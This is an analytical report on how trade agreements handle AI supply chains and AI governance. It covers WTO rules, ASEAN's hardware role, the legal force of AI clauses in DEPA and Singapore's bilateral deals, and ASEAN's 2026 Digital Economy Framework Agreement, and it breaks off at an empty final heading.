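# Trade Agreements as Instruments of AI Governance and Supply-Chain Resilience

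## What trade agreements do and where AI enters them

A trade agreement is a treaty that sets the terms on which states trade goods, services or data with each other. For much of the twentieth century, these agreements mostly covered tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Later agreements added services, patents, product standards and electronic commerce, and since about 2020 governments have also included clauses on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these clauses cover inputs to AI, such as chips, minerals and data centres. Others cover how states should regulate AI, what data may cross borders to train it, and what inspectors may demand to see. It is an open question whether these clauses secure the supply of AI or make AI safer.

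### The duties of a WTO member

Most trade agreements build on the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members conduct nearly all world trade. Its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) governs services. Both agreements contain two duties of equal treatment.

Trade lawyers call equal treatment of all WTO members most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment. If a state grants an advantage to one trading partner, it must extend it to every other member, immediately and unconditionally. The Hinrich Foundation (2017), a philanthropic body that promotes trade, gives the example that if South Korea charges a 5 per cent duty on mobile phones, it must charge 5 per cent on phones from any member. METI, Japan's trade ministry, points out that the rule covers regulations as well as tariffs.

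National treatment means treating foreign and domestic suppliers equally. If a country levies a 5 per cent sales tax on domestically made servers, it may not tax the sale of foreign servers at 10 per cent once they have cleared customs. It may still charge an import duty on them at the border, up to the ceiling it has promised.

A free trade agreement breaks the MFN rule because its members give each other tariff rates that outsiders do not get. According to METI, Article XXIV of the GATT permits this if the members remove barriers on substantially all trade among themselves and do not raise barriers against anyone else. The rationale is that such a group adds to free trade overall only if its members open up to one another broadly, rather than exchanging concessions on selected products or shutting out other countries.

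The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) estimates that 72 per cent of world goods trade ran on MFN terms at the end of February 2026, down from an earlier 80 per cent. The drop is due to new tariffs, above all those the United States imposed from April 2025, since the share of trade under preferential agreements barely moved, from 17 to 16 per cent. In 2022 about 23 per cent of trade qualified for a preferential rate, but firms claimed one for only 17 per cent of trade, partly because proving where a product originates takes paperwork that is not worth the trouble when the ordinary tariff is already low.

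### Four kinds of agreement

A free trade agreement, the classic preferential deal, removes most tariffs among its members and usually includes chapters on services, investment and intellectual property. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is an example.

A digital economy agreement is narrower, covering data, electronic commerce and digital technology. Much of it concerns matters such as whether a firm may move customer data abroad or whether two countries accept each other's electronic invoices, and it has little to do with tariffs on goods. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), signed on 14 November 2026, is one example.

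In an executive tariff deal, a head of government negotiates tariffs without seeking the legislature's approval. The second Trump administration has made many, including its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, which exchange tariff terms for market access and security alignment. Manak, in *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, a running guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that these deals give Congress no role and allow constant modification and quick termination. They are also hard to reconcile with Article XXIV's requirement to remove barriers on substantially all trade. Indonesia agreed to eliminate 99 per cent of its tariff barriers on American industrial and farm goods, but the United States kept a general tariff of 19 per cent on Indonesian ones, with some exemptions.

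A political declaration records shared intentions but creates no legal duty. The Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025, a US-led statement on AI supply chains, is the leading example in this field. Governments can agree on a declaration in weeks and abandon it just as quickly.

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a binding trade agreement. The US–UK Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025 contains quotas for cars and beef, as a trade treaty would, but Manak notes that it "does not constitute a legally binding agreement". Both governments still carried out parts of it.

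### From negotiation to joint committee

A conventional trade treaty takes a long time to conclude. Officials negotiate the text chapter by chapter, often for years, and lawyers then check and translate it. Ministers then sign the treaty, which fixes its text but in most cases does not yet oblige their states to carry it out. Until then, the states are committed only to not defeating the treaty's purpose. Each government next seeks whatever approval its constitution requires, commonly a vote in parliament, and formally notifies the others that it has ratified. The treaty enters into force on the date, or after the number of ratifications, set in its closing articles, and normally only for the states that have ratified it.

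After that, a joint committee of officials from the member states takes over. It oversees implementation, discusses disagreements over what the text means and proposes amendments. The committee may matter more than usual for AI, because if a text takes three years to negotiate and two more to ratify, its clauses will reflect AI as it stood five years earlier. The committee is the obvious place to update them.

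Executive deals skip some of these steps, and Indonesia's shows the risk. According to Manak, the two governments announced their deal on 15 July 2025, concluded a framework text a week later and signed the full agreement on 19 February 2026. The next day the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers statute behind the American tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The administration replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent surcharge under another law, which does not allow different rates for different countries. The country-specific rate that Indonesia had spent seven months negotiating therefore no longer had a legal basis. A slower treaty with a vote in Congress would have had a firmer legal basis in the US, but even older agreements gave limited protection from the surcharge. Among trade agreement partners, only qualifying goods from Mexico and Canada, and textiles and clothing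 from six Latin American countries, were exempt.

### The forms in which AI crosses borders

A hospital in Manila that wants an AI system for reading X-rays can buy a scanner with the software inside, subscribe to a service that runs on computers in another country, or download the model and run it on its own machines. The medical result may be identical, but the trade rules differ, because trade law developed around the distinction between goods and services and has only patchy rules for data.

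**Physical inputs** are the minerals, chemicals, chips, servers and network equipment that AI runs on. The WTO keeps a list of such "AI-enabling goods", and its March 2026 figures put trade in them at US$4.18 trillion in 2025, about a sixth of all goods trade. Growth has since sped up. This trade grew by 67 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier and made up 47 per cent of all growth in goods trade, according to *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9% as AI boom offsets* (Keaten, 2026). These figures probably overstate AI's role because the list follows customs codes, which identify a product and not its use. A processor for an office laptop can therefore count alongside one for an AI data centre. The estimates also change, with the WTO putting growth for 2025 at 21.9 per cent in March and at 31 per cent in October.

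The GATT applies to all of these goods, as does the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which bars product standards and testing rules that discriminate or restrict trade more than their purpose requires. The Information Technology Agreement has done the most for AI hardware, by abolishing duties on semiconductors, computers and many other products. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), its 82 members account for about 97 per cent of world trade in information technology goods, and they give the zero rate to every WTO member. A new trade agreement can therefore do little to cut tariffs on chips, at least between the main producers and buyers. It can still include commitments on export bans, licences, investment or access in a shortage, and recent agreements contain many of these. Tariffs matter more for some other countries. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards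 the AI era*, part of a review of Southeast Asia's digital trade, puts the average ASEAN tariff on AI-enabling goods at about 3.6 per cent in 2022, below the world average of 5.3 per cent, but Cambodia's was above 10 per cent.

**Services** include cloud computing, remote access to a model, data processing and installation by engineers who travel to the customer. The WTO estimates that world exports of computer services reached US$1.22 trillion in 2025, more than double their 2019 level. Nobody knows how much of that is AI, because trade statistics record which service a firm sold, not how the firm produced it. An experimental WTO estimate, based on surveys of which firms use AI, puts the European Union's "AI-enabled" services exports in a handful of sectors at US$525 billion in 2024. That category would include a consultancy that drafts its reports with a chatbot, so the figure measures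 how widely exporters use AI more than it measures trade in AI.

Under the GATS, unlike under the GATT, each member lists the sectors it is willing to open and the conditions it attaches, and it owes national treatment only in those sectors. The WTO reports that 116 members have made commitments on telecommunications and about 60 per cent of members on computer services. Many of these commitments are more restrictive than what the countries actually practise, so a foreign AI firm may currently have access that no treaty protects.

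**Data and models** fit WTO rules least well. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, are stored as a file. WTO members have argued for years over whether such digital products count as goods or services, and according to the WTO they had not, by 2025, discussed what the answer means for AI systems. The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, protects software, trade secrets and copyright works in training data, although it does not mention AI. Members have also had a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions since 1998, but in 2024 they extended it only until March 2026, and they were split over renewing it again. No WTO agreement establishes a general right to move data across borders or sets out when a state may demand access to a program's source code. Those rules come from preferential and digital economy agreements, which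 is why much of the argument about trade law and AI oversight concerns those agreements rather than the WTO.

### ASEAN's place in the supply chain

ASEAN is a regional organisation of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. They range from one of the richest economies in the world to some of the poorest in Asia, and few of them develop advanced AI. According to the OECD, Singapore's AI firms received US$12.7 billion in venture capital between 2015 and 2024, 80 per cent of the total for AI firms in ASEAN. American AI firms received US$594 billion over the same years. The region matters to AI because it makes and houses the hardware.

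After a factory has etched circuits onto a silicon wafer, other plants cut the wafer into chips, seal each one in a protective package with electrical contacts and test it. This assembly and testing needs more labour and less capital than the etching, and companies have placed much of it in Southeast Asia since the 1970s, with Malaysia as the best-known centre. Singapore also has factories that make the chips themselves, and *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) puts its share at around 10 per cent of world production. A data centre can't use an advanced processor until it has been packaged and tested, so a stoppage at this stage can hold up everything after it.

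Data centres are the newer business in ASEAN, where investment in AI-ready centres has passed US$50 billion, including US$25 billion in Malaysia, US$9 billion in Singapore and US$8 billion in Thailand, according to 2024 studies cited by the OECD. The centres need imported processors, so they depend on other governments' export rules, chiefly those of the United States.

The region's role in mineral supply is still more potential than actual. Indonesia is a leading producer of nickel and of tin, the main ingredient of the solder that joins chips to circuit boards. In its deal with the United States, it agreed to lift restrictions on exports of critical minerals and to develop its rare earths with American companies, as Manak describes. But China supplies about 90 per cent of the world's processed rare earths, by Ang's account, and buyers remain just as dependent on China if the ore has to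 go there for processing.

Geography is another reason. US imports from China fell by 29 per cent in 2025, and the WTO notes that the United States bought significantly more from Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam while ASEAN's imports from China rose. Some of this may be Chinese goods reaching the United States indirectly, though research cited by the WTO, with data up to 2024, found that such trade accounted for only a small part of the decline in direct trade. Either way, the United States and China now both have strong views about what passes through Southeast Asia, and the region's governments negotiate with both.

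### Securing AI and governing it

The resulting texts tend to conflate two aims. One is to secure the supply of AI, so that a country can get the chips, power, data and models it wants at a tolerable price, even in a crisis. The other is to govern how AI behaves, so that a system does not injure patients, leak personal data or help someone build a weapon.

Until recently, separate texts dealt with the two aims. The WTO finds that most international initiatives on AI set out principles and voluntary guidelines on ethics, safety and transparency, and make little or no reference to trade. Trade agreements that mention AI mostly recognise its economic potential, and fewer name areas for cooperation such as research or regulation. As the two sets of texts merge, words such as "trust", "security" and "governance" are used for both aims. An economist whom Ang quotes calls Singapore a "trusted node"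 for AI supply chains because it offers "strong governance, regulatory credibility, capital markets, logistics" and good data centres. The economist is praising Singapore as a reliable place to do business. That praise doesn't depend on Singapore's governance of AI itself, such as the model testing done by its AI Safety Institute.

Some measures serve one aim and leave the other untouched. A zero tariff on servers makes AI cheaper whether or not the models running on them are safe. Vietnam's AI law of late 2025, which sorts systems by risk, does nothing to relieve a chip shortage. Other measures put the two aims in conflict. A rule that every imported AI system must pass a safety test will delay some imports, and a treaty clause that forbids such delays may also rule out the test. Measures are harder to judge when a government claims both aims at once. Since 2022 the United States has blocked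 sales of advanced processors to China. The ban can be defended as a safety measure, on the ground that it keeps dangerous capabilities out of a rival's hands, but it sets no standard for the models that American companies train on the same chips.

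## How firmly an AI clause binds

The effect of an AI clause, whether it concerns supply or safety, depends partly on how much freedom it leaves the states that signed it. Lawyers judge that freedom mainly by the verb in the clause and by whether another party can take a breach to arbitration. The AI clauses in trade agreements use weak verbs, usually weaker than those in the same treaties' rules on data and software.

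### A scale of legal force

Imagine a group of states drafting a treaty article on testing AI systems before release. They could word it in at least five ways, from weakest to firmest:

1. "The Parties recognise the importance of testing." The states record a shared opinion, which nobody can breach. Arbitrators might still use it to interpret other articles.
2. "The Parties shall endeavour to require testing." Each state must make an honest effort. A state that tries and fails has kept its promise, and it is hard to prove that a government never tried.
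3. "The Parties shall cooperate on testing." Each state must take part in some joint activity. Refusing every meeting would be a breach, but no state has to test anything.
4. "Each Party shall require testing", in a treaty that exempts this article from dispute settlement. A state without a testing rule breaks international law, but the other parties can do little except protest.
5. The same words, with dispute settlement. Another party can ask arbitrators to rule on the breach.

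The first three levels are cooperation clauses because none of them requires a result. Some texts use "should", which is a recommendation and falls between the first and second levels.

Researchers disagree about how strongly "shall endeavour" binds. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (Sisto and van der Marel, 2025) relies on TAPED, a database of digital trade clauses whose coders treat the phrase as non-binding, on a par with "recognise". *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) calls it a "strong commitment" and gives it four points out of five. TAPED's reading seems closer to how such a clause would fare in a dispute. Because "shall endeavour" is the most common operative phrase in AI clauses, any estimate of how many of them bind depends heavily on which reading is used.

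The scale also does not account for vague wording or broad exceptions, either of which can leave a firm clause with little practical effect. If a treaty provided that each party "shall adopt an AI governance framework", a government could comply by publishing a two-page document. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which joins ASEAN states with China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, forbids its members to block business transfers of data, except where a legitimate public policy requires it. Khorana and Mahate point out that a footnote leaves the necessity of such a policy to "be decided by the implementing Party", so a state that complains about a restriction has very little basis for a challenge.

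### The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020, and its AI article has become a standard reference for later drafters. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) publishes the 2020 version as *Text of the DEPA*. Article 8.2 starts at the lowest level of the scale, where the parties "recognise" that AI is spreading and that ethical and governance frameworks for it are important. At the next level up, they "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of such frameworks and, in doing so, "shall endeavour to take into consideration" international principles such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values.

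An annex to DEPA exempts four articles from dispute settlement: those on equal treatment of digital products, encryption, cross-border data transfers and the location of computers. The AI article is not exempt, so a member could, in principle, take another to arbitration over AI but not over a blocked data transfer. This is odd, because the AI article only commits members to try, whereas the data-transfer article contains an unqualified "shall allow". The negotiators presumably exempted the articles under which they might lose a case and saw no danger in the rest.

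If New Zealand withdrew all its AI guidance without replacing it, Chile could request arbitration. But Chile would have to show that New Zealand had made no effort to promote a framework, and New Zealand could answer with a consultation paper or a record of meetings. The AI article therefore has the procedure of the fifth level but the substance of the second. The data article, by contrast, imposes a firm duty but is exempt from arbitration. Anyone who ranks clauses by their verbs alone will miss this difference. According to the newsletter post *DEPA*, the members amended the agreement's data rules before South Korea joined in 2024, so the exemptions may have changed.

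### Singapore's bilateral agreements

Singapore is a party to most of the early agreements with an AI article. *Institutional Arrangements and Dispute Settlement Mechanism in Major Digital Trade Agreements* (2022) counts six major digital trade agreements in the Asia-Pacific and credits Singapore with a key role in setting common rules.

Singapore's agreement with Australia, signed two months after DEPA, has the firmest AI wording of the group. Under Article 31 of the chapter published by Australia's foreign and trade ministry (DFAT) as *Digital Economy*, the two governments "shall cooperate" by sharing research and industry practice, promoting responsible use of AI, and encouraging commercial and academic collaboration. This wording is at the third level, but the governments cooperate "in accordance with their respective relevant policies", so one that changes its policy can do less. On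 developing governance frameworks, the part closest to safety, the commitment is only "shall endeavour". By contrast, the chapter's source-code clause, three articles earlier, begins "Neither Party shall require".

The agreements with the United Kingdom and South Korea took a different legal form. Each replaces the electronic commerce rules in an existing free trade agreement, according to the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) and the signed Korean text published by MTI. In both, the general cooperation article provides that the parties "shall endeavour to cooperate". Their AI articles also use "shall endeavour", according to a guide attached to the *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body.

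The Korean article is short and close to DEPA's. The British one is longer and also covers technologies such as distributed ledgers and digital twins. It adds risk-based regulation to the principles the parties recognise and lists activities that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging information and taking part in international forums. These additions give officials more ideas for joint work but don't raise the level of obligation.

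Later agreements have not steadily become firmer. The European Union and South Korea concluded a digital trade agreement in 2025, after both had adopted comprehensive AI laws at home. EUbusiness's list of its contents includes data flows, privacy, source code, consumer trust and spam, but no article on AI. The closest reference in the Council of the EU's official text is in the preamble, which mentions a separate partnership for work in "new and emerging areas of the digital economy". The agreement thus sets detailed rules for digital trade but leaves newer technologies largely to that partnership.

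### How many agreements mention AI

The most cited count comes from *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (IPS, 2025), by three authors at the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP). It traces the first mention of AI to the 2019 China–Mauritius free trade agreement. It counts 16 agreements worldwide that mentioned AI by January 2025, about 2.5 per cent of the total, and 14 of them involved economies in Asia and the Pacific. Nine of those 14 had provisions specifically on AI, while the other five mentioned it within broader cooperation. The count is nearly two years old, so it omits ASEAN's DEFA, among others.

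AI clauses are rare. The sixteen agreements that contain them are 2.5 per cent of about 640 agreements, and would be a little over 4 per cent of the 375 that Khorana and Mahate count as in force. The clauses are also vague. Six of the nine agreements with dedicated provisions promote international frameworks for AI without naming any. The other three, all signed by the United Kingdom, refer to the OECD's AI principles or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative.

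Sisto and van der Marel count far more, 137 agreements with 537 "AI-related" provisions, using a database that ends in 2022. They include any provision on a subject that affects the inputs to AI, such as duties on electronic transmissions, privacy, data flows, trade secrets and source code. They class 60 per cent of these provisions as binding, but the binding ones are concentrated in customs duties and intellectual property. Non-binding wording is much more common in newer subjects, including data sharing and technical standards. Most of the binding provisions they count would exist even if language models did not, so their figures don't show that most treaty law on AI is binding.

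### An index of AI provisions

Khorana and Mahate try to measure the strength of AI clauses as well as their number. They examine 16 agreements that bind 50 countries, or 24 parties if the EU and ASEAN each count as one. ESCAP also counts 16 agreements, but the two sets differ. Khorana and Mahate include the EU–Canada agreement of 2016 and the CPTPP, a Trans-Pacific trade pact signed in 2018, both of which predate the first mention of AI in ESCAP's count.

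For each agreement they look at five domains: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities (which they call data sovereignty) and domestic data infrastructure. Breadth is the number of domains that an agreement covers. Depth is the strength of each provision, which they score from 1 to 5 on three attributes:

- Structure runs from a footnote (1) to a whole chapter (5).
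- Location runs from a side agreement (1) to a dedicated section of the main text (5).
- Commitment runs from recognition (1) to an enforceable obligation (5).

A domain can therefore earn 15 points and an agreement 75. The average agreement gets 30 points, or 40 per cent, and the median one gets 40 points. DEPA happens to land exactly on the average. Applying the authors' scale to their own classification of its provisions gives this:

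| Domain | Structure | Location | Commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Cross-border data flows | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Open government data | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Location of computing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic data infrastructure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 13 | 7 | 30 |

DEPA's AI article adds nothing to its score, because none of the index's five domains is AI itself. The index measures rules about data, which matter to AI developers, on the view that these rules are the trade-relevant core of AI governance. A treaty that required every member to test powerful models before release but contained nothing on data would score zero. A ban on requiring companies to keep data in the country typically scores 14 out of 15, although it limits what a regulator may demand. A high score can therefore mean that a state has given up regulatory powers, and it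 is not evidence that AI in that state is safer.

Khorana and Mahate also make errors in scoring DEPA. They grade privacy and data flows as mere recognition, but the 2020 text provides that each party "shall adopt or maintain a legal framework" for personal information and "shall allow" data transfers. They leave the location of computing blank, although Article 4.4 covers it. They grade open government data as a full obligation while quoting the words "shall endeavour", which earn four points on their scale. Scoring DEPA as they score the same wording in the CPTPP, and correcting the open government data grade, would raise it from 30 points to 53, well above the median. Even that score would be too high, because the articles on data transfers and computing are outside dispute settlement and the index has no grade for unenforceable duties.

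The broader reported pattern is more believable because it rests on many agreements and fits the treaties themselves. All 16 agreements deal with data flows, 12 with privacy, seven with the location of computing, four with open government data and one with domestic infrastructure. Governments have put these subjects into the main text of treaties faster than they have accepted firm obligations on them. Agreements among countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and New Zealand tend to have the firmest wording, and those centred on ASEAN the softest.

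### The Digital Cooperation Organization's model

The Digital Cooperation Organization published its model agreement in February 2026 for governments to adapt in their own negotiations. None of its member states was then party to an agreement with an AI provision, so the model shows what newcomers take from existing texts.

The first paragraph of Article 15 of the Digital Cooperation Organization's model agreement lists the same three areas of cooperation as the Australia–Singapore agreement, in almost identical words. The second and third paragraphs follow DEPA closely, down to the phrase "trusted, safe and responsible use of AI technologies". But the drafters weakened the verbs. They changed "shall cooperate" in the Australia–Singapore agreement to "should cooperate", and DEPA's "shall endeavour to promote" governance frameworks to "should promote". The organization's commentary still describes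 the provision on governance frameworks as a "shall endeavour" duty, possibly a leftover from an earlier draft.

The fourth paragraph, which is more original, covers automated decisions in trade administration, such as software that selects containers for customs inspection or helps decide who gets a licence. The parties "shall" promote openness and accountability in these systems "where appropriate" and as far as their own laws allow, including by sharing practice on human oversight and on ways to challenge a decision. The commitment is narrow, but it covers systems that governments control directly, and an importer could tell whether they had acted on it. The words "where appropriate" weaken it considerably.

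Enforcement is also weak. A party that alleges a breach can request consultations, which the other must enter within 60 days. If those fail, a third party can help if both sides consent. After 90 days the parties may go to arbitration, but they must agree in writing on the forum, the rules and the choice of arbitrators for that dispute, so a government that expects to lose can withhold its agreement. Even the one "shall" in the AI article therefore ranks no higher than the fourth level.

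### Do cooperation clauses change anything?

One objection is that clauses without a required result have no effect, because governments that already wanted an AI framework will write one anyway and the others can comply by attending a few meetings. The closest evidence comes from earlier attempts to use trade agreements for non-trade goals. World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports a comparison between agreements with non-enforceable provisions and agreements with no such provisions. The comparison found no evidence that the non-enforceable provisions affected labour standards or civil rights.

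That finding weakens the case for soft AI clauses, but it doesn't support the usual remedy of making them enforceable, because enforceable provisions showed no significant relationship with the outcomes either, apart from a decline in workers' representation under agreements to which the EU was not a party. Labour rights are also an imperfect comparison. Complying with a labour clause often means imposing costs on a country's own established industries, whereas complying with an AI clause mostly means writing rules where few exist, and outside advice might have more influence on that work.

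Defenders of cooperation clauses reply that the clauses work without legal pressure, by spreading standard wording and giving regulators a reason and a channel to learn from each other. Some add that soft wording can lower trade barriers by itself. Sisto and van der Marel offer the main statistical evidence for this claim. They use a gravity model to test whether trade in AI-intensive sectors was higher where agreements had deeper AI-related provisions. The model estimates trade between pairs of countries after allowing for each country's circumstances in each year and for lasting features of the pair, such as distance. For an agreement at the top of their depth scale, binding provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade and non-binding ones with about 12 per cent more.

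The near-tie is fragile, since both estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Non-binding provisions did best on data flows and on newer topics such as standards and data sharing, while binding ones did best on customs duties and privacy. The two kinds tend to appear in the same agreements, which makes their effects hard to separate, although testing them together made little difference to the results by subject.

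The study's trade data run from 2000 to 2020, the year DEPA and the Australia–Singapore agreement were signed, so it can't have measured the effect of their AI articles. Its "AI-intensive" sectors are also broad, and include real estate and wood products, where about 7 per cent of European firms used any AI in 2021. The result gives some reason to think that soft provisions on data help trade, but no information about whether soft provisions on AI make anyone safer.

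The evidence that wording spreads is stronger, because it is visible in the texts. Phrases from DEPA and the Australia–Singapore agreement reached the Digital Cooperation Organization's model within six years, among governments that had no AI clause of their own. Khorana and Mahate also find that countries with many agreements reuse their templates. Their division of countries into "rule-makers" and "rule-takers" is less convincing. They define a rule-maker as a country in the top quarter for both its accumulated score and how fast that score grows. Japan and Canada have the highest totals, but a country can sign many demanding treaties without having written them. Wording may also weaken as it spreads, as the model's "should" illustrates. Common wording could still make it easier to agree on something firmer later, though no AI clause described here has yet become firmer.

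Agreements such as DEPA could plausibly build regulators' capacity, but there has been very little measurement of this effect. MTI's text of DEPA obliges members to report on their plans and progress at each meeting of its joint committee, and to commit resources to cooperation within the limits of their capacities. These procedural duties are firmer than the AI article and could keep officials working on a subject that the article leaves optional. As follow-up elsewhere, the ESCAP paper lists memorandums on AI cooperation between South Korea and Singapore in 2022, and between Australia and each of those two countries in 2024, all building on earlier bilateral agreements. However, none of these works tests whether regulators became better at their jobs as a result.

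The countries in those memorandums also already had capable regulators. According to the IPS article, almost none of the poorest countries are party to agreements with AI provisions, though Cambodia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates is an exception. The article adds that many developing countries lack the expertise to negotiate or apply such rules. The Digital Cooperation Organization's model, written partly for such countries, provides for technical assistance "subject to the availability of resources". Its list of subjects for training regulators includes digital trade, data governance, cybersecurity and competition, but not AI.

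## ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement

On 14 November 2026, the trade ministers of all eleven ASEAN states signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Metro Manila. The agreement covers AI, and its members include Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, poor countries of the kind that earlier AI clauses mostly left out. It therefore has to work both for Singapore, which tests AI models at its own safety institute, and for neighbours where only about a fifth of people make or receive digital payments. The negotiators let members move at different speeds, which suits payments well but suits only some of the rules a government might want for AI.

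### From launch to signature

ASEAN's economic ministers launched the talks in September 2023. They already had a blueprint, Boston Consulting Group's *Study on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2024), which the firm prepared over eight months with Australian government support and later released as slides. The slides give December 2023 as the formal start of negotiations and the end of 2025 as the target for finishing them.

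On 24 October 2025, after 14 rounds of negotiations, the ministers announced that they had "substantially" concluded the agreement, according to *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), a briefing from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. In trade diplomacy, this means the main terms are settled but some text is still open. Settling the rest took seven months. The negotiating committee had a 15th meeting scheduled for November 2025 and held its 18th in March 2026. On 7 May the ministers told their officials to resolve the outstanding issues, and the officials did so in Manila on 27–29 May, according to a statement by their chair (ASEAN, 2026). Legal experts then reviewed the wording before the November signing.

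Timor-Leste had joined ASEAN only in October 2025. Late in the talks, Satvinder Singh, ASEAN's deputy secretary-general for economic matters, said the country would join the DEFA "when ready", according to GovInsider's *ASEAN’s digital economy framework to cement regional integration*. But Timor-Leste signed with all the other members.

The agreement will enter into force 180 days after signing, on 13 May 2027, and will replace the 2019 ASEAN Agreement on Electronic Commerce. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) attributes both points to Singapore's trade ministry, and *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives the same 180-day interval.

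That date may not hold for every member. Before the talks ended, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the agreement would need domestic approval in member countries, including ratification by the Philippines. JETRO expected it to enter into force only in late 2027 or 2028, and thought Indonesia or Vietnam might take longer over politically sensitive data provisions. The 2019 agreement also took nearly three years to take effect, from its signing in January 2019 to December 2021. The DEFA may start on the fixed date for members that have finished their procedures and later for the rest, but the governments have not explained how the 180-day period relates to ratification.

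### What is known about the text

ASEAN negotiated the DEFA behind closed doors and signed it without releasing the text. 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that none of the sources checked up to 15 November had published the articles or the ratification procedure. Nobody outside the governments can yet examine the AI article, the dispute settlement provisions or the exceptions clause by clause, as one can with DEPA. Official summaries list the agreement's topics, but the best guides to the likely content of the clauses are the consultants' recommendations and JETRO's forecast, both of which predate the final text.

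The May statement lists nine areas. Four concern transactions: digital trade, cross-border e-commerce, payments and digital identity. The others are data and privacy, online safety and cybersecurity, competition, the movement of skilled digital workers, and emerging technologies. These match the nine topics that Boston Consulting Group proposed, so its study evidently shaped the agreement's scope. AI appears in the statement once, as an example of an emerging technology. *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026), a summary written after the signing, describes the aim in this area as using technologies such as AI to promote innovation and prepare economies for opportunities and challenges. This aim is mostly about using AI, and the summary mentions safeguards under data protection and online consumer protection instead.

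The consultants recommended that members implement an ethical and governance framework for AI based on international principles, align their approaches to AI governance and standards, and cooperate on regulation, for instance through a committee of regulators. The first recommendation resembles DEPA's AI article. The second goes further, because governments can each promote an ethical framework without making their rules more alike. If the signed text requires members to align their approaches, that clause would be one of the more ambitious on AI in any trade agreement.

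JETRO's November 2025 briefing forecasts weaker provisions on emerging technologies, which would set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice without binding obligations, since most members have no AI regulation of their own to build on. That would put the provisions at the second or third level on the scale of legal force. This outcome seems more likely, given how ASEAN has handled similar subjects, although Vietnam's adoption of an AI law a few weeks after the briefing slightly weakens JETRO's reasoning. The forecast is also compatible with Cepeda's description of the DEFA as ASEAN's first standalone, "legally binding" digital economy agreement, because a treaty can be binding as a whole while its AI article obliges members only to cooperate.

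It is unclear whether one member could take another to arbitration over AI. ASEAN's economic agreements usually refer disputes to a common protocol, which provides for panels and appeals, but no member is known to have taken a case through it. The negotiators may also have exempted individual articles from dispute settlement, as DEPA's did. JETRO expected the data rules to let each state judge for itself which restrictions are necessary, as the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) does. The trade body techUK, in a June 2026 note carried by Wired-Gov, likewise expected a ban only on "unnecessary" requirements to keep data in the country.

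### How some members can go first

Officials have explained the agreement's flexibility more clearly than any other part of it. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told reporters after the signing that members ready for a particular initiative can start it and let others join later. In Cepeda's account, Gan said this would let ASEAN "progress not at the slowest member". The flexibility was also necessary to get eleven signatures, since the pact had to reflect "the diverse state of readiness among member countries", as CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026) puts it.

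The idea is older than the DEFA. ASEAN normally decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto. Its 2007 Charter allows "flexible participation" in carrying out economic commitments, if members agree by consensus to use it. One form of this is the ASEAN Minus X formula, under which all members agree on a commitment but some carry it out later. Under Gan's description, a few members could also design a project that the others have not yet agreed to join.

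Both differ from a transition period, which Boston Consulting Group also listed as a way to accommodate unequal members. RCEP, for example, gives some countries extra years to implement certain provisions, after which they must comply. An open door, at least as Gan described it, has no deadline, so a government can stay outside indefinitely without breaking a promise.

Gan gave the example of a group of countries opening cross-border data flows in a particular sector, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. If Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand did this for medical scans, their health and privacy regulators would first have to agree which scans the project covers, whether hospitals must remove patients' names, and who is responsible for a leak. A Thai hospital could then send X-rays to a diagnostic service in Singapore, and a developer could train a model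 on images from all three countries. Vietnam would take on no new duties, and its hospitals would gain no new right to send or receive scans. To join later, Vietnam would presumably have to accept the safeguards the first three had chosen.

It is still undecided who would judge whether Vietnam is ready to join, and if the founding members do, they could keep out a competitor. Vietnam may also object to safeguards it did not help write. If the founders change the terms each time someone joins, hospitals that built their systems around the original terms will have to pay to adapt them. A good text would settle these points in advance, for example by publishing the entry conditions and letting the agreement's joint committee hear complaints.

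### Payments and AI rules compared

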